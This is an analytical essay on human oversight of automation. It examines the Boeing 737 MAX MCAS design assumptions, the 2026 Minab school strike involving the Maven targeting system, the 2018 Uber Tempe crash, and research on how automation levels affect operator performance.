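| The hazard rating still held at 2.5 degrees | A new simulator assessment in 2016 | Boeing; FAA staff had only fragmented information | The stabiliser overpowered the pilots' pull on the column |
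| Pilots did not need to know about MCAS | A request to the FAA in March 2016 | Boeing and an FAA official who did not know of the redesign | Pilots had to diagnose a system they had never heard of |

The third assumption was undocumented. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had discussed repeated activation during development but had not included its reasoning in the formal certification records.

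Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Other people at Boeing had raised both points. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming against the software, another engineer wrote that a pilot who kept fighting it could eventually leave the aircraft badly out of trim. The second engineer did not think this was a safety issue.

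### Four seconds and ten seconds

In an ordinary runaway, the electric motor drives the stabiliser continuously towards its limit. Pilots learn to respond by holding the column, disconnecting the autopilot and flipping the cutout switches. FAA guidance assumed that they would recognise the failure and complete the procedure within four seconds. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no studies to support the guidance on recognition and reaction times, and noted that pilots in real accidents had sometimes taken much longer.

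Unlike an ordinary runaway stabiliser, MCAS ran for a few seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and started again five seconds later. A pilot who trimmed and felt the aircraft respond could reasonably think the problem had gone away. The 737 also had an older system, called speed trim, that moved the stabiliser automatically, so some unexpected movement of the trim wheel was normal.

Boeing had early evidence that pilots might need more than four seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser. In simulator tests reported in November 2012, two of its pilots faced this failure during a steep turn. One recovered in about four seconds with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft gained too much speed to recover.

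An engineer then asked colleagues whether pilots with training and knowledge of MCAS would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume some would not. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that anyone had reported it to the FAA, and no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

This test predates the 2016 redesign and used a manoeuvre outside normal airline flying, so it does not show what would have happened on the accident flights. But the pilot's response time determined whether the failure was recoverable or fatal, and one of two professional test pilots responded too slowly. Boeing could have followed up with a larger test using ordinary airline crews.

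### The alerts that the simulator left out

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second lowest of four categories, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure may increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control.

To check the rating, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. The pilots felt the column get heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the stabiliser to move this way, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no conflicting speed or altitude readings. The NTSB concluded that neither the tests nor the written safety assessment had considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' choice of procedure.

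The omission matters because the alerts pointed to other problems. The stick shaker warned of a stall, and the disagreeing displays suggested unreliable airspeed, which has its own checklist. The Lion Air first officer was reading that checklist while the captain countered the trim. The NTSB compared this situation with Air France 447, whose crew also struggled to identify the cause of a series of messages.

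At least some people at Boeing knew that a faulty sensor would trigger other warnings. Notes from a June 2016 review meeting mention the stick shaker as one of the systems that would react, and record the conclusion that MCAS was "small in comparison" and needed no redesign. The engineers apparently treated the extra warnings as a reason to worry less.

Boeing reassessed the hazard after increasing MCAS's authority in 2016. Pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the hazard rating at "major". NTSB's account suggests that this second assessment also left out the alerts. If so, it could not have revealed the problem. The international panel also found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the wider use of MCAS. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the change many times and that FAA staff had observed the new version in test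 flights.

### Why pilots did not hear about MCAS

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. In 2013, employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. They agreed to keep calling it MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim.

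On 30 March 2016, senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it. In 2022, a jury acquitted him of fraud charges over what he had told the FAA.

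Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that employees had repeatedly described the system by name to regulators and customers, and had sometimes called it new. Southwest Airlines, for example, had received a presentation about it in 2014. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the aim was to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without overloading them with details.

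This argument has some merit, since pilots cannot learn how every piece of software works, and the runaway procedure does stop MCAS whatever the cause. But a pilot has to recognise a runaway before using the procedure. It would have helped pilots to know that one bad sensor could make the aircraft lower its own nose, and that MCAS would activate again after five seconds. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) recommend in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that manufacturers explain any departure from their usual design philosophy to existing users. Boeing had traditionally given pilots the final say over the controls, so pilots had little reason to expect software that kept counteracting their inputs.

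Pilots on more than 80 percent of the fleet also lacked a working alert for when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 but did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

### How the safety case depended on the pilots

The safety case for MCAS, the argument that it was safe enough to use, treated the pilot as one of the barriers between a broken sensor and a crash. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly, so it rated a false activation as "major", which meant the design did not need a second sensor. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would respond too slowly, the rating would have been "catastrophic", and FAA guidance says that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe.

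The guidance let manufacturers assume in their calculations that pilots would always take the right action, provided the failure was recognisable and dealing with it did not overload the crew. Engineers usually take "major" failures to be those that may occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, and "catastrophic" ones no more than once in a billion. Suppose that MCAS activated falsely once in 100,000 hours and that the aircraft crashed whenever the crew failed to stop it. To keep crashes to no more than one in a billion hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail, and a test with a handful of pilots cannot show that crews are that reliable.

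Boeing's documents describe the four-second recovery as depending on "pilot training to recognize the runaway" and on teamwork, which suggests that Boeing expected pilots to have some help. Boeing made its assumption about pilots less likely to be true when it removed MCAS from the manual, but it did not change the safety rating that relied on that assumption.

MCAS was meant to be a small handling aid, and it left nearly all the flying to the pilots. When it went wrong, they had to work out what it was doing, override it and keep flying, with several false warnings going off at once. Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job applies here, even though the pilots had been flying by hand. They had never learned to supervise MCAS because they did not know that they were supervising it.

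### Crews and maintenance

Many people have argued that better pilots or better maintenance would have prevented the crashes. The crew on the Lion Air flight before the crash did land safely, with the same faulty sensor and no knowledge of MCAS. The captain of the flight that crashed kept the aircraft under control for several minutes using only the trim switches, so he had time to find the cutout switches.

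Indonesia's investigators named nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing set events in motion but that the crash also required the other factors. Boeing's included its assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor and the lack of guidance on MCAS. The investigators also blamed a repair shop that had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, missing information in the maintenance log, and the crew's poor communication and workload management. An investigator quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance as issues* suggested that the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent.

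The evidence against the airline is fairly strong. The engineer who installed the sensor did not record the results of the test that should have revealed the fault. He gave investigators photographs, but one showed a time before the sensor arrived and others were of a different aircraft. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, the investigators thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft, and found 31 pages missing from its October maintenance logs. Instructors had also noted for years that the first officer struggled with manual flying and situational awareness.

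Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed the crash on MCAS and a false sensor reading. The US and French investigation agencies agreed that MCAS was central to the crash, but objected that the report said too little about the crew. The Americans argued that the pilots could have recovered by following the existing procedures, and the French criticised the crew's actions and teamwork, including before MCAS first activated. The Ethiopians suspected that the sensor had an electrical fault dating from manufacture, while the Americans thought a bird had probably struck it.

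The NTSB's 2019 report criticised Boeing's assumptions but did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it does not clear either crew. Still, the crews' mistakes do not justify the assumptions. Boeing assumed that stopping MCAS would take no exceptional skill, even though airlines around the world employ pilots who are slow with a checklist or communicate badly under stress. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight also needed several activations to work out what was happening. Maintenance errors explain how the Lion Air aircraft got a bad sensor, but a design that depends on one sensor has to be safe when that sensor fails for any reason.

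### Repairs to the software, the training and the rules

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA required new software that compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and its stabiliser movements must leave pilots able to control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA also required a working sensor-disagreement alert on every MAX.

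With these changes, the aircraft's safety depends much less on pilots reacting quickly. A single bad sensor should no longer activate MCAS, and a crew that reacts slowly to a false activation should still be able to control the aircraft.

Pilots must now train in a simulator before flying the MAX. They practise dealing with MCAS, a runaway stabiliser and false angle-of-attack readings, and their manuals now describe MCAS. Boeing's original assessments had relied on its own pilots, but in September 2020 regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the proposed training with airline pilots of varied experience.

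A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also limited the certification of new airliners that lack a modern alerting system, which helps pilots see which problem to deal with first. Congress exempted two more versions of the MAX from this limit in 2022. In return, it required Boeing to add another check on angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence a false stick shaker. Airlines must fit both to existing MAX aircraft within three years of the FAA's approval of the largest version, the MAX 10.

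The NTSB wanted manufacturers to reconsider their assumptions about pilots on all large US airliners, taking every likely alert into account, and it wanted the FAA to develop proper methods for testing those assumptions. The FAA and the industry had already concluded in a joint 2002 study that existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory. In 2024 the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance on safety assessments and tightened the rules on combinations of failures, some of which may be hidden. These changes help with broken equipment, but finding out how long an ordinary crew takes to understand an unfamiliar failure still requires experiments with ordinary crews.

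## The Minab school strike: human approval at machine speed

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base, and US records still listed it as military. The US military was using a program called the Maven Smart System to suggest and rank targets, but officers had to approve each one. The officers knew far more about their software than 737 MAX pilots had known about MCAS. The strikes went ahead even though senior commanders had reportedly received warnings that the information behind the targets was years old.

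### What Maven does and what people do

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to detect people and vehicles in drone video. Google worked on it first but left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over (Shabibi, *Maven's dawn*, 2026). According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven suggested targets during the planning for Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven also uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude's role as scanning and summarising documents.

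| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports | Collect intelligence and update the target database |
| Analysing it | Detects objects and summarises documents | Judge whether a site is military |
| Choosing | Suggests and ranks targets | Nominate targets, review them legally and approve them |
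| Acting | Helps plan the strike and assess the damage | Order the strike |

Maven's suggestions are at level four on the ten-level scale of automation, the same level as a bail recommendation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Many possible targets come from a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains. Each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. Lawyers review the targets that officers nominate, and a three-star commander usually approves them. Albergotti's sources say reviewers look again in the last day or two before a planned strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images.

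A further step, called target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Centcom vetted the targets in Iran.

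### The strike

The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images found that a wall has separated the school from the naval base since 2015. The school had its own entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the target database. People reviewed the site several times without correcting its entry there.

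The missiles hit the school in the first hours of the war, while parents were on their way to take their children home. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to a preliminary military inquiry, Centcom officers had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data.

Reports differ on what the planners thought the building was. One of the Washington Post's sources said the planners had identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there. An old label can explain why planners would mistake the building for a factory or a depot, but a commander's supposed presence would have been a new reason to strike, and someone would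 have had to consider the site again.

The death toll is also uncertain. The UN mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) cites Minab's prosecutor, who counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported at least 175 in early March. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* later attributed a total of 168 to state media, but Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* attributed 168 children and 14 adults to them, 182 in all. Since the prosecutor and the UN mission both counted about 120 children, 168 is more likely to be the total than the number of children.

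The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime. It accused the US of recklessness, which means knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting civilians and going ahead anyway. The White House rejected the report. Cooper had acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

An officer from outside Centcom submitted a first version of that inquiry in April. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Most of what we know about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting their own agency.

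### A database entry that had expired

The best-supported explanation is that the target database was out of date. The Decoder reports that the database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so an analyst could discover that a target had become a school without the people who chose targets finding out.

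The entry was presumably correct until the building became a school, so the assumption behind it had expired. An entry checked last week can look exactly like one that nobody has checked for ten years, unless the system shows when each was last checked.

Precise coordinates can make a wrong description of the target harder to notice. The UN experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles apparently went where the planners had aimed them. The error was in the description of what stood there, so a more accurate missile or more accurate coordinates would not have helped.

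But old data cannot be the whole explanation. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the planners' imagery was seven years old. It would therefore date from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area already existed. If the report is right, the reviewers had images that showed the changes and either missed them or did not look closely.

A correct entry would almost certainly have prevented the strike, with or without Maven. Military experts told Albergotti that officials would have taken the site off the list if they had identified it as a school. But the commanders' checks were supposed to catch incorrect entries, and they failed too.

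### Warnings, time and staff

Senior officers received messages saying that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to a CNN report summarised in Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* states that these alerts were in the Pentagon's target-development platform. Two of CNN's sources said commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.

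If these sources are right, the system marked its information as expired. We don't know whether the alert was also visible to the final approver, or how many other targets had one. The Decoder reports that in the mid-2010s, target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If entries for Iran were similarly old, the alert may have appeared so often that commanders could learn little from it about any particular building.

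The checkers were probably overstretched as well. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Centcom. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for targeting jobs even in 2017.

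The Pentagon had also cut a programme that might have caught the mistake. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that top commanders had all wanted to keep it. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources, as cited by EconoTimes.

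Lack of time explains less about the strike than it seems to. The DIA or Centcom could have corrected the entry at any point in the seven years between the analyst's note and the strike in February 2026. The US also helped choose when the war began. Centcom could have left old, unchecked targets until the second day, whereas a Patriot crew cannot postpone its decision when a missile appears to be coming towards it.

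### Did people trust Maven too much?

The evidence for over-reliance is weaker. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school as one of the sites for the first day, and that some Centcom staff had trusted its recommendations too much. According to the same report, work on lists of proposed targets now took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

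Former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti in March that the human analysts who built and maintained the target lists were to blame. Maven was mostly useful for unknown or moving targets, whereas this site had probably been on a list for years. A former senior defence official likewise told the Washington Post that they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

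Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

These accounts are compatible. Analysts may have left a false entry in the database, Maven may have recommended the site because of that entry, and officers may have checked the site less carefully because Maven recommended it. Palantir could then be right that the software worked as intended with the data it had. But a program that turns old entries into a ranked list for the first day of a war can make its users trust those entries more than they should.

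The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. That does not settle the matter either, because the radiologists in the mammography experiment also had the final say, and automation bias still affected them.

To show that people relied too much on Maven, researchers would need to know how often reviewers rejected its suggestions and whether they rejected proposed targets more often before they had Maven. An experiment would be better. The military could give reviewers old target files, some with deliberately outdated entries, and show Maven's recommendation for a random half of the files. If reviewers caught fewer outdated entries when they saw a recommendation, that would be good evidence of automation bias. If they caught equally few either way, the problem would be the files or the review procedure.

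### How much time did each target get?

The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That is the average time between strikes, and it is almost no help in working out how long people spent on reviews, so it doesn't prove that nobody could have checked the targets properly.

Reviewers can work in parallel, and they do much of their work before the strikes begin. Since the school was hit so early in the war, officers had almost certainly approved the target before the 24 hours began. The same 1,000 targets could have received two hours of review each if 40 reviewers had worked ten hours a day for five days, or less than two and a half minutes each if four reviewers had checked them all in one ten-hour day.

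To calculate the real figure, we would need to know:

- how many candidate targets people reviewed, including the ones they rejected;
- how many reviewers there were, and how many hours they spent on this work;
- how many targets had an earlier approval, and whether anyone checked those again;
- whether the final approver considered targets one at a time or in lists.

The number of people who share the approvals may matter most. Forty reviewers can divide the work, but a single commander who has to approve 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day has 36 seconds for each. At that speed the commander can only trust that somebody else has checked. We could not infer how long anyone spent on the Minab school even from a generous average, because reviewers may spend hours on a sensitive site and seconds on one listed in the database as a naval facility.

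Faster software can shorten each review without anyone deciding to be careless. If reviewers have 100 hours to check 100 proposed targets, each gets an hour. If Maven helps planners propose 1,000 targets and nobody adds reviewers, each gets six minutes. Commanders could instead use the time Maven saves on paperwork for more checking, in which case the software would amplify human judgement. By 11 March, Centcom had hit 5,500 targets, so it seems to have used at least some of that time to strike more.

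### Early use in Somalia

One strike can't show whether Maven makes such errors more or less common. Shabibi tried to find out by looking at Somalia, where US forces received Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, published the analysis with The Intercept in November 2026. The analysis found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that Maven had made strikes safer.

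The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so the analysis cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. It can only compare periods, and other things changed between them. In March 2017, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and the US carried out more of them over the next two years. If the number of strikes doubles and each kills as many people on average as before, deaths will double even if the software makes no difference.

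Counting deaths per strike would only partly solve this problem. If Maven finds more targets, it may be partly responsible for the extra strikes, and a per-strike rate would hide the deaths they caused. The title of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, correctly describes the order of events, but the study's design cannot show that AI caused the increase. The analysis does weaken the claim that Maven has already been shown to protect civilians.

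Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software had correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody still had to judge who was in it.

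### Patriot and Aegis

The US military had encountered the problem of nominal human control long before Maven. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile and killed both crew members. Ten days later another battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after its system apparently indicated a ballistic missile.

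Patriot crews could stop a launch, but they had very little time. The Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly was faulty, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army trained its operators to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the displays and training as well as the software.

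The Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, argues that the Navy uses Aegis quite differently from how Patriot crews used their system. A ship's captain decides in advance which threats Aegis may engage and how much it may do without further approval. Crews practise with these settings and can stop the system from firing. Scharre thinks this makes the automation an extension of the captain's judgement, whereas Patriot crews had largely handed their judgement over to the machine.

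The Navy's approach seems sensible, but its record does not prove it is safer. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The system's data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but some crew members reported that it was descending. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. The Patriot batteries in 2003 also had many more chances to hit a friendly aircraft, because they were operating beneath thousands of friendly flights.

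If the Navy's practice were applied to Maven, commanders would decide before a war what the software may recommend. They could, for example, bar it from recommending any fixed site whose entry nobody has checked in the past year. They could make that decision calmly, without a thousand other targets waiting.

### Checking targets against public information

AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that software could have noticed the new walls by comparing satellite images, and that a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag questionable targets for a person to review.

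The extra work might be modest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and the check flags 8 of them along with 50 military sites. Reviewers would have 58 targets to examine. At half an hour each, that is 29 hours of work, which a team of six could finish in a day.

The software would miss the other two civilian sites, and reviewers might examine them less carefully because it had not flagged them. Public maps are also incomplete in many war zones. An enemy might add false schools to a map to protect real bases, so a flag should lead to an investigation rather than automatic removal from the list.

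Image recognition has limits too. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. These figures are old, and spotting a camouflaged vehicle is harder than noticing a new wall around a building that has stood in the same place for years.

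Commanders had reportedly already received warnings and ignored them, so one more warning would help only if it had consequences. The system could block a flagged target until a named person had examined recent evidence and recorded a reason for keeping it. A commander in a hurry could then no longer keep a doubtful target on the list just by ignoring an alert.

The military has reported few changes since the strike. In March it was bringing in more analysts to vet targets. The Pentagon later announced a programme for AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a step towards automatic checks. By August the Pentagon was considering whether to restore part of the civilian-harm programme.

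Commanders may also have learnt little from the inquiry. Cohen's sources said in July that, while US forces were still striking Iran, Centcom let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learnt from interviews. They said nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and was taking longer because the failures went back years. None of the reported changes would stop a commander from approving a target whose information is flagged as out of date.

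## Driving automation: what happens as the human role shrinks

Officers using Maven still had to approve each target, but in driving the human role varies from car to car. Some cars only warn an inattentive driver, some steer while the driver watches, and some carry passengers without a driver. This range makes driving a good test of the common belief that automation becomes more dangerous as people have less to do.

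### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Drive, apart from that one task |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road constantly and take over whenever necessary |
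| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Stay in the driver's seat and take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing |

According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not yet exist. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund.)

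A higher level of automation does not mean better driving. A shuttle that drives slowly around a car park with no driver is at Level 4, while a car that can cross a city without a mistake is at Level 2 if someone still has to watch it.

The human's job changes most at Level 2, where the driver mostly stops driving and starts monitoring, a task Bainbridge thought people did badly. At Level 3 the driver may look away, so the car has to give notice before handing back control. UN rules for Level 3 motorway systems generally give drivers at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop itself. At 65 mph, a car travels about 950 feet (290 metres) in that time. The handover is safe only if the software can still drive that far. Otherwise, the driver needs to be watching already, as at Level 2.

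### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's software, which did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber was trying to build a car that needed no driver, but during testing the operator had much the same job as a Level 2 driver.

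NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
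| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

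Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not to lessen the severity of an unavoidable one.

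The misclassification probably mattered more than the delay. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase the braking only gradually. Under these limits, a car at that speed needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, so it could still have stopped if the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly. The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact, and braking immediately under the same limits would have reduced the impact speed by only a few miles per hour.

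The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have confused each other, and the brakes had no way to decide which system to obey. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph instead of 39. (The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.)

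### The operator

With the factory braking off and the software's own braking restricted, the operator was the last safeguard. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards. Her phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been looking at the tablet that displayed information from the driving software, but it was showing nothing that needed a response.

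The operator had looked down for 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation, and concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

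Uber assumed that one person could reliably catch whatever the software missed. It had cut the number of people in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). Uber rarely checked the recordings from the in-car camera that faced the operator. The company had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

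Like Boeing's assumption about pilots, this assumption justified weaker protection elsewhere. Uber could accept a braking delay and switch off the Volvo system because the operator was there. But an operator who has sat through dozens of uneventful trips is less likely to be watching when the software fails and she is needed.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to deal with complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

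Uber later put a second person back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also changed its software to remember an object's movements after reclassifying it. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the car hit her. If so, Uber could have fixed the fatal error without relying on a more attentive operator.

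### Do people do worse as the machine does more?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and measured how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 means it always went with a lower one.

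| Outcome | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help while it worked and hurt when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The result for awareness is less certain than the others, since four of the 11 experiments found no effect and two found the opposite.

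The trade-off looked strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that spanned this change, the scores were +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers suggest that people stay aware of a situation partly by deciding what to do about it. This would explain why drivers can cope when a map they follow fails, but not when a car that decides for them fails. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for where the trade-off becomes strongest.

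The scores also rank results without measuring their size, so an experiment where people took half a second longer to respond could count as much as one where they lost control completely. Most participants were students working on simulated tasks.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from a general rule. They therefore think researchers should study real work settings and draw design principles from them. In their experiment with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator, they did not find the trade-off.

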